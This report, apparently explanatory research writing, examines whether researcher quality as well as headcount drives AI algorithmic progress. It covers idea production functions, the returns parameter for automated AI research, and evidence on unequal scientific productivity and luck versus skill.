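# Research quality versus quantity as input to algorithmic progress

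## What counts as research input: headcount, ability and effective effort

Algorithmic progress is the part of progress in artificial intelligence that comes from better methods, as opposed to more or faster chips. When researchers find a better network architecture, training procedure or data, a system of a given ability needs less computation. The usual measure is software efficiency (S), which is how much AI capability a given amount of computation yields. Physical training computation multiplied by S gives effective compute, so a large model built with old methods can be compared with a smaller one built with new methods.

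Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or one doubling of S about every nine months. Progress in image recognition was slower. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an OpenAI finding that the computation needed to train an image recogniser to a fixed accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a doubling time of 16 months. Older kinds of software also became more efficient. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show that the chess engine Stockfish needed less and less computation to play at the same strength between 2013 and 2024, with a jump in efficiency in 2020 when its developers added neural networks.

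Algorithmic progress comes from research, and most attempts to explain or forecast it start from the number of people doing that research. But people differ in what they contribute, and so do AI systems. This report is about whether those differences matter for the forecasts, which requires introducing a few concepts first.

### The idea production function

The standard equation goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, who wanted a theory of growth that fitted the record of the industrialised countries. Later economists moved it from whole economies to single technologies. Applied to software efficiency, with N for the number of researchers, it reads:

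growth rate of S = θ · N^λ · S^(−β)

The constant θ only sets the units. N^λ is current research effort, and S^(−β) is the factor by which all past progress slows further progress.

The parallelisation exponent λ describes how research effort grows with the number of people working at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the effort. Below 1, the effort less than doubles, because some researchers pursue the same idea or wait for each other's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found the effect to be fairly strong.

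The difficulty exponent β governs how fast further gains become harder as S rises. If β is positive, each percentage point of improvement takes more research effort than the last, while at β = 0 the difficulty stays constant. The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling chip density on the usual schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

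*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, derives its default β of 0.32 using a λ of 0.4. With those values, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate of S by about 32 percent, and each later doubling of S lowers that rate by about 20 percent.

The returns parameter, r = λ/β, is the ratio of the two exponents. It is the number of times S doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If S grows at a steady rate while N keeps rising, the growth in N^λ must exactly offset the decline in S^(−β), so λ times the growth rate of N equals β times the growth rate of S. This makes r equal to the growth rate of S divided by that of N, so the two trends are enough to estimate it.

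Estimating λ and β separately is much harder because it requires a record of how progress responded when research input rose or fell. The *GATE* model fixes r at about 1.25, based on earlier work on software, and derives β from it, with roughly an order of magnitude of uncertainty. Erdil and colleagues write that, in practice, often no measure of research input fits the record significantly better than λ = 0, which would mean that research input had no effect. Nobody believes that, but it shows how weakly the data constrain λ, the parameter on which the treatment of quality depends.

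The parameter r attracts so much attention because it determines whether progress speeds up or fizzles once AI systems do the research themselves. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI system writes one paper a month, two papers double software efficiency, and doubled efficiency lets the same hardware run two systems. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and progress speeds up. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second, and the threshold between fizzling and speeding up is r = 1.

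### More copies, faster copies, better copies

A human research workforce grows mostly by hiring. AI research labour can grow in three ways, and the toy model above includes only one of them.

Running more copies of a model increases N. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a developer who has finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power used to train a frontier model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second.

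Copies can also run faster. If every researcher and every experiment in a laboratory ran at double speed, the laboratory would do two years of work in one, with the same duplicated effort and dead ends. Its annual progress would roughly double whatever the value of λ, so speed, s, goes outside the exponent, giving s·N^λ. This assumes that experiments speed up too. A researcher who thinks twice as fast but waits just as long for a training run to finish gains much less.

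Better copies are hard to count as research input because a better researcher has ideas that the old one would not have had, or needs fewer attempts to reach the same result. Researcher quality, q, is how much one researcher achieves relative to a reference researcher with the same time and resources.

Developers can trade these against one another. They can use a gain in training efficiency to make a cheaper model of the same ability or a more capable model at the same cost. Forethought cites GPT-3.5 Turbo as an example of the first and GPT-4 of the second, and says developers tend to be more excited about the second. A weak model can also produce better work by thinking longer. If an AI system needs thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one, ten million copies amount to only a few thousand experts. A count of copies is therefore nearly meaningless without an estimate of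 how much each one contributes.

### Quality inside or outside the exponent

The simplest way to account for both headcount and ability is to count research labour in efficiency units. A researcher who achieves twice as much as the reference researcher counts as two. A laboratory of 100 people, all of quality 1, has 100 efficiency units. If it replaces ten of them with people of quality 5, it has 90 + 50 = 140 units with the same headcount.

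Adding up quality like this assumes that five ordinary people can replace one person of quality 5 on any task, including having an idea that none of the five would have had. It also assumes that nobody's output depends on who they work with, and that a person's q is the same for writing code as for deciding what to work on. These assumptions may be roughly right for routine engineering, but they are open to doubt for the rest of research.

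Suppose the adding up is fine. There remains the question of where q goes in the equation, and a good part of the later argument turns on it. One option is to put it inside the exponent, so that effort is (q·N)^λ. The other is to leave it outside, so that effort is q·N^λ. With λ = 1 the two are identical. With λ = 0.5, a round number chosen for illustration, they come apart:

| Laboratory | Efficiency units | Effort, quality inside | Effort, quality outside |
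|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people of quality 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 people of quality 1 | 200 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 100 people of quality 2 | 200 | 14.1 | 20 |
| 90 people of quality 1, ten of quality 5 | 140 | 11.8 | 14 |
| 140 people of quality 1 | 140 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

Doubling headcount multiplies effective effort by 1.41 whether quality, q, is inside or outside the square root. Doubling quality multiplies effort by 1.41 if q is inside and by 2 if it is outside. If q is outside, a laboratory therefore gains as much effective effort from doubling its researchers' quality as from quadrupling their number.

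The case for the outside reading is that λ is below 1 because people working at the same time don't know what the others are about to find, and so waste effort. One person of quality 2 doesn't duplicate her own work or need to coordinate with herself. The case for the inside reading is that a good deal of quality is only volume. Someone who runs twice as many of the obvious experiments as her colleague will duplicate other people's work twice as often, as two colleagues would.

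Part of the disagreement is about the units of research quality, q. "Twice as good" can mean that one researcher is worth two ordinary ones. This measures q in headcount, so q should multiply the number of researchers before the exponent λ is applied. "Twice as good" can also mean that a laboratory full of such researchers makes twice the progress, in which case q should multiply the result after the exponent is applied. Measuring q in one sense and using it in the other gives a wrong answer, by a factor that grows as λ falls.

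Cunningham and colleagues use the inside form. They write the effective number of AI researchers as K·C^γ, where K is the computation spent on running the models, C is a measure of their capability, and γ determines how much capability counts relative to quantity. Their γ of roughly 0.15 to 0.3 comes from research on how far extra computation when running a model can replace extra computation in training. It is therefore a rate of exchange between quality and quantity, which suits the inside form. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the composite score they use, one extra point makes each copy count for about 16 to 35 percent more. They put little trust in the figure because it combines two studies with different tasks and model generations, and they say that the returns to intelligence in research are poorly understood.

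The outside form has its own difficulty because it needs a single q for a mixed laboratory. The table uses the average, 1.4, but if the ten most able people choose the problems for everyone else, the relevant q may be much closer to 5. Choosing problems well is a separate skill, usually called research taste.

### Why experiment compute is a separate input

AI research relies on experiments, which need computing power. Experiment compute is the computing power available for trying out research ideas, and it makes up most of a laboratory's total. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only a tenth of OpenAI's research computation went into the final training runs of its models, and the rest went into experiments.

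Compute per researcher should be kept separate from q. A researcher given ten times the chips will probably get more done, but she has not become a better researcher, and someone else with the same chips might have gained as much. The definition of quality therefore holds resources fixed. The separation also matters for λ. If a laboratory hires without buying chips, each person gets a smaller share of the machines, and the result can look like researchers duplicating one another's work when they are actually waiting for compute.

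How much adding researchers alone can achieve depends on how well they substitute for compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard approximation. If a firm spends its money sensibly, an input's share of the budget approximates the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by one percent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, so ten percent more researchers with the same chips would bring only about three percent more effort. The rule holds for small changes, but if researchers and compute are strong complements, a large increase in one of them alone brings less and less. The one study they cite that tried to measure how well the two substitute for each other was inconclusive.

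Forethought takes the problem seriously but doesn't consider it fatal. Almost all the historical evidence on r comes from years in which compute was growing fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra compute. But better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast certain properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. Weighing these points, Forethought lowers its best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed, a range that includes values on both sides of the threshold at 1.

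### What a headcount leaves out

Most estimates of r measure research input by headcount or something close to it. For computer vision, Forethought relies on an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in the field as its input and found a median of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For algorithms in general, Forethought makes a cruder estimate that r is about 4, since efficiency improved by about 28 percent a year in the median class of algorithm while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. It advises treating this second estimate with great caution. Both estimates give every researcher equal weight.

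Economists have long known that headcount is a simplified measure of research input. Bloom and colleagues estimate the *effective* number of researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. Erdil and colleagues reply that this measure can also be wrong, because the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. They add that where to draw the boundary of the field is also a matter of judgement. The input to chess engines could be the few people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who writes game-playing programs, and in a young field the narrow group can grow far faster than the broad one.

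Estimates based on headcount could miss changes in researcher quality. If average quality rose or fell during the period studied, N was not the true input and the measured r is off. Forecasts could also miss future changes in quality, even with a perfect historical record. If human quality barely moved during the years in the data, we can learn from them how much adding researchers helps, but almost nothing about how much improving them would help. An AI workforce whose q doubles periodically would be outside that experience. With λ at 0.5 and quality outside the exponent, each doubling of q would have the same effect as a fourfold increase in staff, but a forecast that tracked only the number of copies would show no change.

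## How unequally research output is distributed

A headcount misses more when researchers differ more in output. Treating everyone as equal would do little harm if the best researchers were only 20 percent better than the average, but if a few percent of researchers produce half the results, most of the people counted contribute very little to the total.

### What the top holds under three distributions

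A normal distribution, or bell curve, arises when many small influences add up. Suppose researchers' yearly output is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 15. The most productive tenth would then average about 126 units each and produce 12.6 percent of the total, only slightly more than their 10 percent share of researchers.

A lognormal distribution arises when the influences multiply. Output itself is skewed, but its logarithm follows a bell curve. The inequality depends on a single number, the standard deviation σ of the natural logarithm of output. Someone one standard deviation above the median produces e^σ times the median, which is 2.7 times at σ = 1. The top fraction p of people hold this share of the total:

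share = Φ(σ − z)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the point on the bell curve with a fraction p of people above it. For the top tenth of people, z is 1.28, so at σ = 1 their share of output is Φ(−0.28), or 39 percent. For the top hundredth, z is 2.33 and the share is 9 percent. At σ = 1.5, the two shares are 59 and 20 percent.

In a power law, the number of people with output x is proportional to x^(−α), and the same inequality recurs at every level. With α = 3, the top tenth of people produce 32 percent of the total, the top hundredth produce 32 percent of the top tenth's share, and so on. A smaller α means more inequality. At α = 2 or below, the average is not stable, because larger samples keep including people whose output is high enough to raise it.

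| Distribution | Top 10% hold | Top 1% hold | Top 0.1% hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 15% of the mean | 12.6% | 1.4% | 0.15% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 39% | 9% | 1.8% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 59% | 20% | 5.6% |
| Power law, α = 3 | 32% | 10% | 3.2% |
| Power law, α = 2.5 | 46% | 22% | 10% |

The lognormal with σ = 1.5 and the power law with α = 2.5 are both heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases hold a large share of the total. They give the top 1% almost the same share, but their shares for the top 0.1% differ nearly twofold. Telling them apart requires good data on the people at the extreme, who are few by definition.

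### Counting papers

In the oldest measurement, from 1926, the American statistician Alfred Lotka counted the entries under every name beginning with A or B in the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916. He found 6,891 chemists and 22,934 papers, and 57.9 percent of the chemists had written only one. The number of authors fell roughly with the square of the number of papers, so about a quarter as many people had two papers as had one, and about a ninth as many had three. His fitted exponent was 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for 1,325 physicists in a historical table of discoveries up to 1900.

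Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, show how much Lotka's result depends on his method. He fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the counts, which statisticians now consider unreliable, and left out the chemists with more than 30 papers, who had written about a sixth of the total. One of them, the biochemist Emil Abderhalden, had 346 entries. Lotka credited joint papers only to the senior author, so he suspected that such totals were not the work of one person.

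With the full data restored, Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, found that a power law with a faster decline at high paper counts fits the chemists significantly better than a pure power law. In his fit, the extra decline becomes strong at around 60 papers. He warns that with almost 7,000 data points even a small misfit looks significant, but the most prolific chemists were still rarer than a pure power law would predict.

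The exponent also varies between fields. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) estimates an exponent of 2.84 for the literature on artificial intelligence, which implies that about 81 percent of authors have a single paper. Output looks less concentrated there than among Lotka's chemists, which may be partly because the field is growing fast and many authors have only just published their first paper.

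In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a stronger claim, which *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) words as half of all papers coming from "the top square root of the total number of scientific authors". Half the papers would come from ten authors in a field of 100 and from a hundred in a field of 10,000, so growth alone would reduce the share of authors who write half the papers from 10 percent to 1 percent.

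Lotka's data on chemists contradict the rule that a group equal in size to the square root of the number of authors writes half the papers. With 6,891 chemists, the 83 most prolific should have written half. The chemists above Lotka's cutoff of 30 papers wrote 3,818 in total, and since nobody wrote more than 346, there were at least 12 such people. Even if the other 71 had written 30 papers each, the 83 would have written only about 26 percent of all the papers. The same calculation for the physicists also gives at most about 26 percent.

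A much larger data set points to strong but less extreme inequality. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (Martin, Ball and colleagues, 2013) analysed some 460,000 papers in the *Physical Review* journals from 1893 to 2009. It divided the credit for each paper among its authors and found that the most productive 20 percent of physicists wrote about 80 percent of the papers. Dividing the credit matters a great deal, because when every author got full credit, the fifty physicists with the most papers were nearly all members of huge collaborations. Only one of them stayed in the top fifty once papers with fifty or more authors were removed.

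### Abilities that multiply

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, offered an explanation for this inequality. While managing a group at Bell Laboratories he collected the publication records of staff at research laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven, and in 1957 he reported that they roughly followed a lognormal distribution. His argument, as the textbook chapter *Productivity of a Scientist* sets it out, starts from what it takes to publish a paper. A researcher must:

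1. find a good problem,
2. make progress on it,
3. recognise a worthwhile result,
4. know when to stop and write,
5. write well enough,
6. make use of criticism,
7. have the determination to submit the paper,
8. make the changes that referees ask for.

A researcher who fails at any of the eight steps produces no paper. If p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, p₂ the second, and so on, a researcher's publication rate is proportional to the product p₁·p₂·…·p₈. Someone twice as good as a colleague at three steps and equal at the other five publishes eight times as much. Someone 25 percent better at all eight publishes about six times as much.

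Taking logarithms turns the product of abilities into a sum. A sum of many independent influences tends towards a bell curve, and a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve is lognormal. The model needs only modest variation in each ability. With eight independent, equally variable abilities, the standard deviation of the sum is √8, or about 2.8, times that of each part. For the logarithm of output to have a standard deviation of 1 (σ = 1), the logarithm of each ability needs a standard deviation of only 0.35. A person one standard deviation above the median is then about 42 percent better than the median at that step. If people who are good at one step tend to be good at the others, the differences can be even smaller.

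The number eight was not measured, however, and Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, reproduced Shockley's curves with only three abilities. He assumed that each ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum. With n abilities, the best possible researcher produces 2^n times the average. At Los Alamos, 161 researchers had published 258 papers in four years, and more than a third of them had published nothing. With three abilities, the maximum is 13 papers per person, and the predicted curve closely matched the real one.

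Data from a single laboratory can hardly distinguish between these two accounts. Among 161 people, a lognormal with σ = 1 also predicts that the best researcher is eight or nine times as productive as the average. Among a million people, it predicts a ratio of more than 70, while Zener's ceiling stays at eight. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how good a researcher could be from the fit to ordinary laboratories. The fit also doesn't show that the differences are all due to ability, since luck at each hurdle would multiply in the same way.

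### Star performers and the "10x engineer"

*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) examined individual performance in 198 samples covering more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A power law fitted the large majority of the samples better than a normal distribution did, which challenged a long-held assumption among psychologists who study ordinary jobs that performance is normally distributed. The paper measured researchers' performance by the number of papers they published in the leading journals of their field.

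Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the skew came largely from the choice of measures. Counting rare successes can turn a modest difference in ability into a large difference in output. Suppose the quality of a person's papers varies around her average with a standard deviation of one point, and a top journal accepts only papers at least two points above the field's average. A typical author meets that standard with 2.3 percent of her papers, while an author whose average is one point higher meets it with 16 percent, seven times as often.

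This is a good objection to inferring ability from a count of successes, but it is weaker when the question is who produces the results. If a field advances mainly through rare breakthroughs, someone who makes seven times as many contributes seven times as much, even if she would score close to the average on a test.

Research output could also follow distributions other than a bell curve or a power law. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley distinguish pure power laws, lognormals, distributions with an exponential tail, and roughly symmetric distributions, and attribute each to a different cause. On Smolinsky's refit, the output of Lotka's chemists has an exponential tail, so output can be very unequal without following a power law all the way up to the most prolific researchers.

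There is a similar dispute about software, which is closer to AI research. The idea of the "10x engineer", a programmer worth ten ordinary ones, goes back to an experiment by Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968), who timed experienced programmers on the same tasks. Some were at least ten times as fast as others, and the most famous ratio, for debugging, was 28 to 1. In *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading*, Lutz Prechelt (1999) objected that this ratio compared people who had worked under different conditions. In a larger collection of experiments, he found that the faster group was typically a few times as fast as the slower one.

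The gap between best and worst is a poor measure of inequality because it grows with the size of the sample. If programmers' speed is lognormal with σ = 0.7, the best of twelve will typically be about ten times as fast as the worst, and the best of a hundred more than thirty times. Yet the top tenth of these programmers would do only 28 percent of the work. A small team can therefore have a tenfold range even if output is distributed much less unequally than in the *Physical Review*. Timing people on a set task also leaves out the choice of what to build, which is the first item on Shockley's list.

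### Papers, impact and contribution

Most of these measurements count papers, and the number of papers is only loosely related to what a researcher adds to a field. *Productivity of a Scientist* gives the example of laboratory technicians whose names appear on hundreds of papers but who rarely get credit for the ideas. The chapter also cites a study of more than 15 million scientists from 1996 to 2011. Fewer than one percent of them published every year, but that group coauthored 41.7 percent of all papers and 87.1 percent of those with more than 1,000 citations. So great scientists tend to publish a lot, but most scientists with many papers make no lasting contribution.

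Researchers also differ in impact per paper, separately from how much they publish. *Quality versus quantity in scientific impact* (Kaur, Ferrara and colleagues, 2014) compared each of nearly a million authors with 1,000 artificial copies. Each copy had the same number of papers as the author, in the same years and disciplines, but each paper's citations were drawn at random from comparable papers. The comparison used the h-index, the largest number h such that h of a person's papers have at least h citations each. If authors differed only in how much they published, few would beat or trail nearly all of their copies. About 30 percent beat practically all of their copies, and another 22.5 percent trailed practically all. The economist Ronald Coase, for example, had a modest h-index for a Nobel laureate, but it was far higher than those of his copies.

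Total impact is the number of papers times the average impact per paper, so inequality in one compounds inequality in the other. If both were lognormal with σ = 1 and independent, total impact would have σ = 1.41, and the top tenth would account for 55 percent of it, compared with 39 percent for either factor alone.

Even citations are an imperfect measure of contribution to progress, which for algorithms would mean how much a researcher's work raised software efficiency. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) points out that citations could be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability is not, for instance if everyone cites the paper that already has the most citations. Lotka's data on physicists provide a little evidence that doesn't rely on citations, because the table he used listed only outstanding discoveries. These were spread about as unequally as ordinary chemistry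 papers. But the physicist Felix Auerbach alone chose the list, and it omits everyone who made no discovery he thought worth recording.

### What researchers would pay for more resources

None of these counts holds resources fixed, as the definition of researcher quality, q, requires, so a researcher with a large grant or a light teaching load can seem more able than she is. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, try to remove the effect of resources without measuring output. They reason that a researcher who can do more with an extra dollar of funding will give up more of her salary to get it. In the simplest case, where output is productivity times input and everyone values a unit of output equally, the most a researcher would pay for one more unit of input is proportional to her productivity.

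They asked professors at about 150 American institutions about such trades, in a survey meant to be representative of the country. The median researcher would give up ten cents of salary for a dollar of research funding, and 68 dollars for one less hour of administrative work. The three economists estimated individual productivity from the answers and from data on each person's time and funding. Within broad fields, a researcher at the 90th percentile is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. The ratio falls to about 29 with narrower fields and further controls. For manufacturing firms, the same ratio is usually between 1.5 and 5.

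If the distribution were lognormal throughout, a ratio of 29 would imply a σ of about 1.3, and the top tenth would hold about half of all productivity. Bertolotti and colleagues find that the upper tail follows a power law, with an exponent equivalent to an α of about 3 to 4 on Lotka's scale, so the most productive researchers are less dominant than in Lotka's paper counts. Productivity accounts for about half of the variance in output, and funding and time account for much of the rest, so output is a poor proxy for q.

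Because researchers differ so much in output, giving resources to the wrong people wastes a lot of potential research. In one model, reallocating funding and administrative duties within each field, without increasing total funding, would raise scientific output by about 160 percent.

These estimates depend on hypothetical choices and on what researchers believe about themselves. Someone who overrates her own work will offer too much for funding, and random error in the answers widens the measured gap. Bertolotti and colleagues therefore treat their figures as plausible upper bounds. The estimates partly agree with outside measures. Researchers with higher estimated productivity publish more, and the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile of field-adjusted citations is 56 in the same sample. But the method cannot separate a professor's lasting ability from advantage built up through earlier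 success.

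## Skill and luck in scientific success

A researcher may owe an outstanding record to skill, luck or both, but only the skill will help with her next project. The distinction matters most for copying, which is impossible with people but routine with AI models. If a laboratory could make a hundred copies of its most successful researcher, every copy would have her skill, but none could count on her luck. How much the copies achieved would depend on how much of her success came from skill.

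### The Q-model

The best-known attempt to separate skill from luck comes from Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They propose that the impact of a paper is the product of two numbers:

c₁₀ = Q · p

Here c₁₀ is the number of citations a paper gets in its first ten years. Q is specific to the scientist and stays the same throughout her career. The other factor, p, is a new random draw for each paper, from a distribution that is the same for all scientists. One can think of p as the potential of the project she happened to choose.

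The model builds on the finding that a physicist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any of her papers, from the first to the last. Sinatra and colleagues, who call this the random-impact rule, found it in the careers of 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he did after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists publish their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their career, but only because that is when they write most of their papers. Shuffling the citation counts among each person's papers produces the same pattern.

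The rule alone is also consistent with a world without skill, so Sinatra and colleagues tested a model in which all papers by all scientists draw their impact from one distribution and scientists differ only in how many papers they write. The model mispredicted how citations of a scientist's best paper rise with the number of her papers. It also failed to reproduce the finding that scientists whose other papers had many citations tended to have a more highly cited best paper. Adding Q to the model fixed both problems.

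Q can be estimated by taking logarithms, which gives log c₁₀ = log Q + log p. Over many papers, the average of log p approaches the same constant for every scientist, 0.92 in this data. A scientist's log Q is therefore the average of her log citation counts minus 0.92. Equivalently, Q is the geometric mean of her citations per paper divided by about 2.5, so someone whose papers typically get 25 citations has a Q of about 10. A single hit barely changes the average of the logarithms, so a high Q requires many well-cited papers.

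Among the physicists, log Q had a variance of 0.21 and log p a variance of 0.93, and the two were uncorrelated. Q therefore accounts for 0.21/1.14, or about 18 percent, of the variance in the log impact of a single paper. A physicist one standard deviation above the median has a Q 1.6 times the median, while a paper one standard deviation luckier than the median gets 2.6 times as many citations. Very successful papers therefore owe more to luck than to Q. If a paper has twenty times the typical number of citations and we know nothing else about its author, our best guess is that her Q is only about 1.7 times the median.

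Q still matters, because doubling it doubles the expected impact of every paper, however widely p varies. The 18 percent figure shows only that these physicists didn't differ very much in Q. The ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile of Q is about 3, far below the 29 or more that Bertolotti and colleagues estimated for the productivity of American professors. The ratio for Q is lower partly because Q leaves out how many papers people write, and partly because the sample includes only physicists who had survived two decades of selection.

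Writing more papers is a poor substitute for a high Q when the aim is one outstanding result. According to Sinatra and colleagues, a scientist with a Q of about 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers before she can expect her best one to reach 30 citations, while a scientist with a Q of 10 who writes the same number can expect her best to reach 250. Doubling the number of papers would add about seven citations to the first scientist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's. Q also identified Nobel laureates better than total citations or the h-index did, and the number of papers was the worst predictor.

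### Hot streaks and other creative careers

Q is less constant than the model assumes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied some 20,000 scientists, 6,200 film directors and 3,500 artists in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*. They confirmed that the biggest hit can come at any point in a career, but found that the big hits come close together. A scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to appear back to back as expected by chance.

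A hot streak is a period in which a scientist's typical impact rises to a higher level, stays there for a while and then falls back. About 90 percent of the scientists studied had at least one, and most of those had only one. A streak typically lasted around four years and could begin at any point in a career, which is why the timing of the biggest hit looks random. Scientists didn't write more papers than usual during a streak, so the change was in quality.

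The effect of copying a scientist during a streak depends on what caused it. If she has become better at her work for a few years, copies made during those years would be better too. But if she has found a rich topic, a hundred copies would all work on it and soon exhaust it.

*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) extended the Q-model to 28 occupations in film, music, books and science. The random-impact rule held in all of them, but the model predicted the size of people's best hits much better in science than in jazz or funk. Luck accounted for 51 to 56 percent of the variance in log impact, and for 52 percent in theoretical computer science.

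These shares are much lower than the 82 percent that Sinatra and colleagues' variances imply for luck among physicists. Even for physics, the variances that Janosov and colleagues report imply 54 percent, so the field doesn't explain the difference. They used a broader database and rescaled the impact of works to compare papers with songs and films. Evidently, the measured share of luck depends a great deal on whose careers the data cover and how one counts impact.

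### What else Q could be measuring

Q is whatever stays constant across a person's works, and Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that ability is only one possible explanation for it. A scientist's education, institution and field could all raise her Q, and the equations would be the same.

Janosov and colleagues calculate a Q of 1,719 for the film director Christopher Nolan and 4.8 for Michael Curtiz, the director of *Casablanca*, whom they present as having had one lucky hit. But they measure impact by the number of ratings from IMDb users, which puts Curtiz, who died in 1962, at a disadvantage, so some of the gap reflects differences between the directors' audiences rather than between the directors themselves.

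Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, shows that reputation can produce much of the pattern without any differences in talent. He starts from earlier work on misprints, which suggested that scientists copy about 80 percent of their citations from other papers' reference lists. In his simulation, 1,000 scientists each publish 25 papers, and the first round of citations is random. In later rounds, scientists copy earlier citations, favoring those to authors with more total citations. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most cited papers, which would almost never happen if every paper had the same chance. Simkin also argues that Sinatra and colleagues miscalculated one of the curves for the model without Q. He finds that, when calculated correctly, that model comes much closer to the data, though the model with Q still fits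 better.

Simkin's simulation shows that reputation could be enough, but not that it is the actual cause. All the simulated papers appear at the same time, so the simulation cannot explain why a physicist's Q is about the same in the first and second halves of her career, as Sinatra and colleagues found for 95 percent of physicists with at least 50 papers. Simkin also does not think that citations are random. He found only six of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists, but that is still 27 percent of the winners, compared with less than one percent of all mathematicians.

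The sociologist Robert Merton described the general problem in 1968 and named it the Matthew effect, after the Gospel line that more will be given to those who have. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, cite a study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) of researchers who had narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant. The winners later received more than twice as much funding as the others. Reviewers had rated the two groups almost the same, so skill can hardly explain the gap. The extra funding does not show that the winners made more discoveries, but it can make them look more able later on.

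Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018) make a more sweeping case for luck in *Talent vs Luck*. They simulated 1,000 people over 40-year careers, and the richest at the end tended to be people of roughly average talent. But the rules of the simulation nearly guarantee this result. Talent follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A lucky event doubles a person's capital with a probability equal to their talent, and an unlucky event halves it regardless of talent. Over six lucky events, someone with a talent of 0.7 can expect 4.2 doublings and someone with a talent of 0.6 can expect 3.6. That difference multiplies capital by about 1.5, while avoiding a single unlucky event multiplies it by 2. The simulation illustrates how large shocks can outweigh small differences in talent, but it is not evidence that real differences are small, because it assumes they are.

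The quality of a person's work may also change over their career. Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023), in *Publish or Perish*, analysed 5.6 million biomedical articles from 1980 to 2009. In a simple comparison by career stage, citations per article first rise and then fall, but this overstates quality at later stages because more able researchers stay in science longer. When they compared researchers only with their own earlier work in the same role, average quality declined throughout the career. First authors at the start of their careers received 19 more citations per article than those at the end, a difference equal to 65 percent of the mean.

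This is hard to reconcile with a constant Q, although the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Yu and colleagues also find that the quality of a researcher's best work changes little with age, which fits the random-impact rule. The decline could also come from changes in a person's circumstances, such as weaker coauthors, though Yu and colleagues find that working with more junior coauthors cannot explain all of it. A Q estimated from a whole career is also an average over years in which the person may have changed.

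### Open-source careers

Software is a useful test because it is closer to AI research than physics or film are, and because its impact can be measured without citations. Ibrahim and Zaki reconstructed careers from 2015 to 2025 on GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code. They counted a person's contribution to one project as a work and measured its impact by how many other software packages came to depend on the project, directly or through one intermediary. Their main analysis used about 14,000 careers, and they held back a similar number to check the results.

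The timing of a programmer's biggest hit was nearly random. The hit came slightly earlier in the career than chance would predict, but moving it to a different tenth of the career for only about 2% of programmers would make the timing match a random draw.

To find out why one work's impact predicts the next, Ibrahim and Zaki looked at how the correlation between two works by the same person changes with the number of positions k between them:

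r(k) = A + B · ρ^k

A lasting personal factor connects works no matter how far apart they are, so it appears as the constant A. Momentum, in which one success temporarily helps the next, fades with distance, so it appears in the second term, where ρ is less than 1. In the main analysis, A was about 0.25 and A/(A + B) was 0.19.

The 0.19 means that the stable factor accounts for about a fifth of the *persistence* of impact, and fading momentum accounts for the rest. A is the stable factor's share of the *total variance* in impact, which is about a quarter, not far from the 18 percent for physicists. Most of the total variance comes from luck with individual works rather than from the stable factor or momentum.

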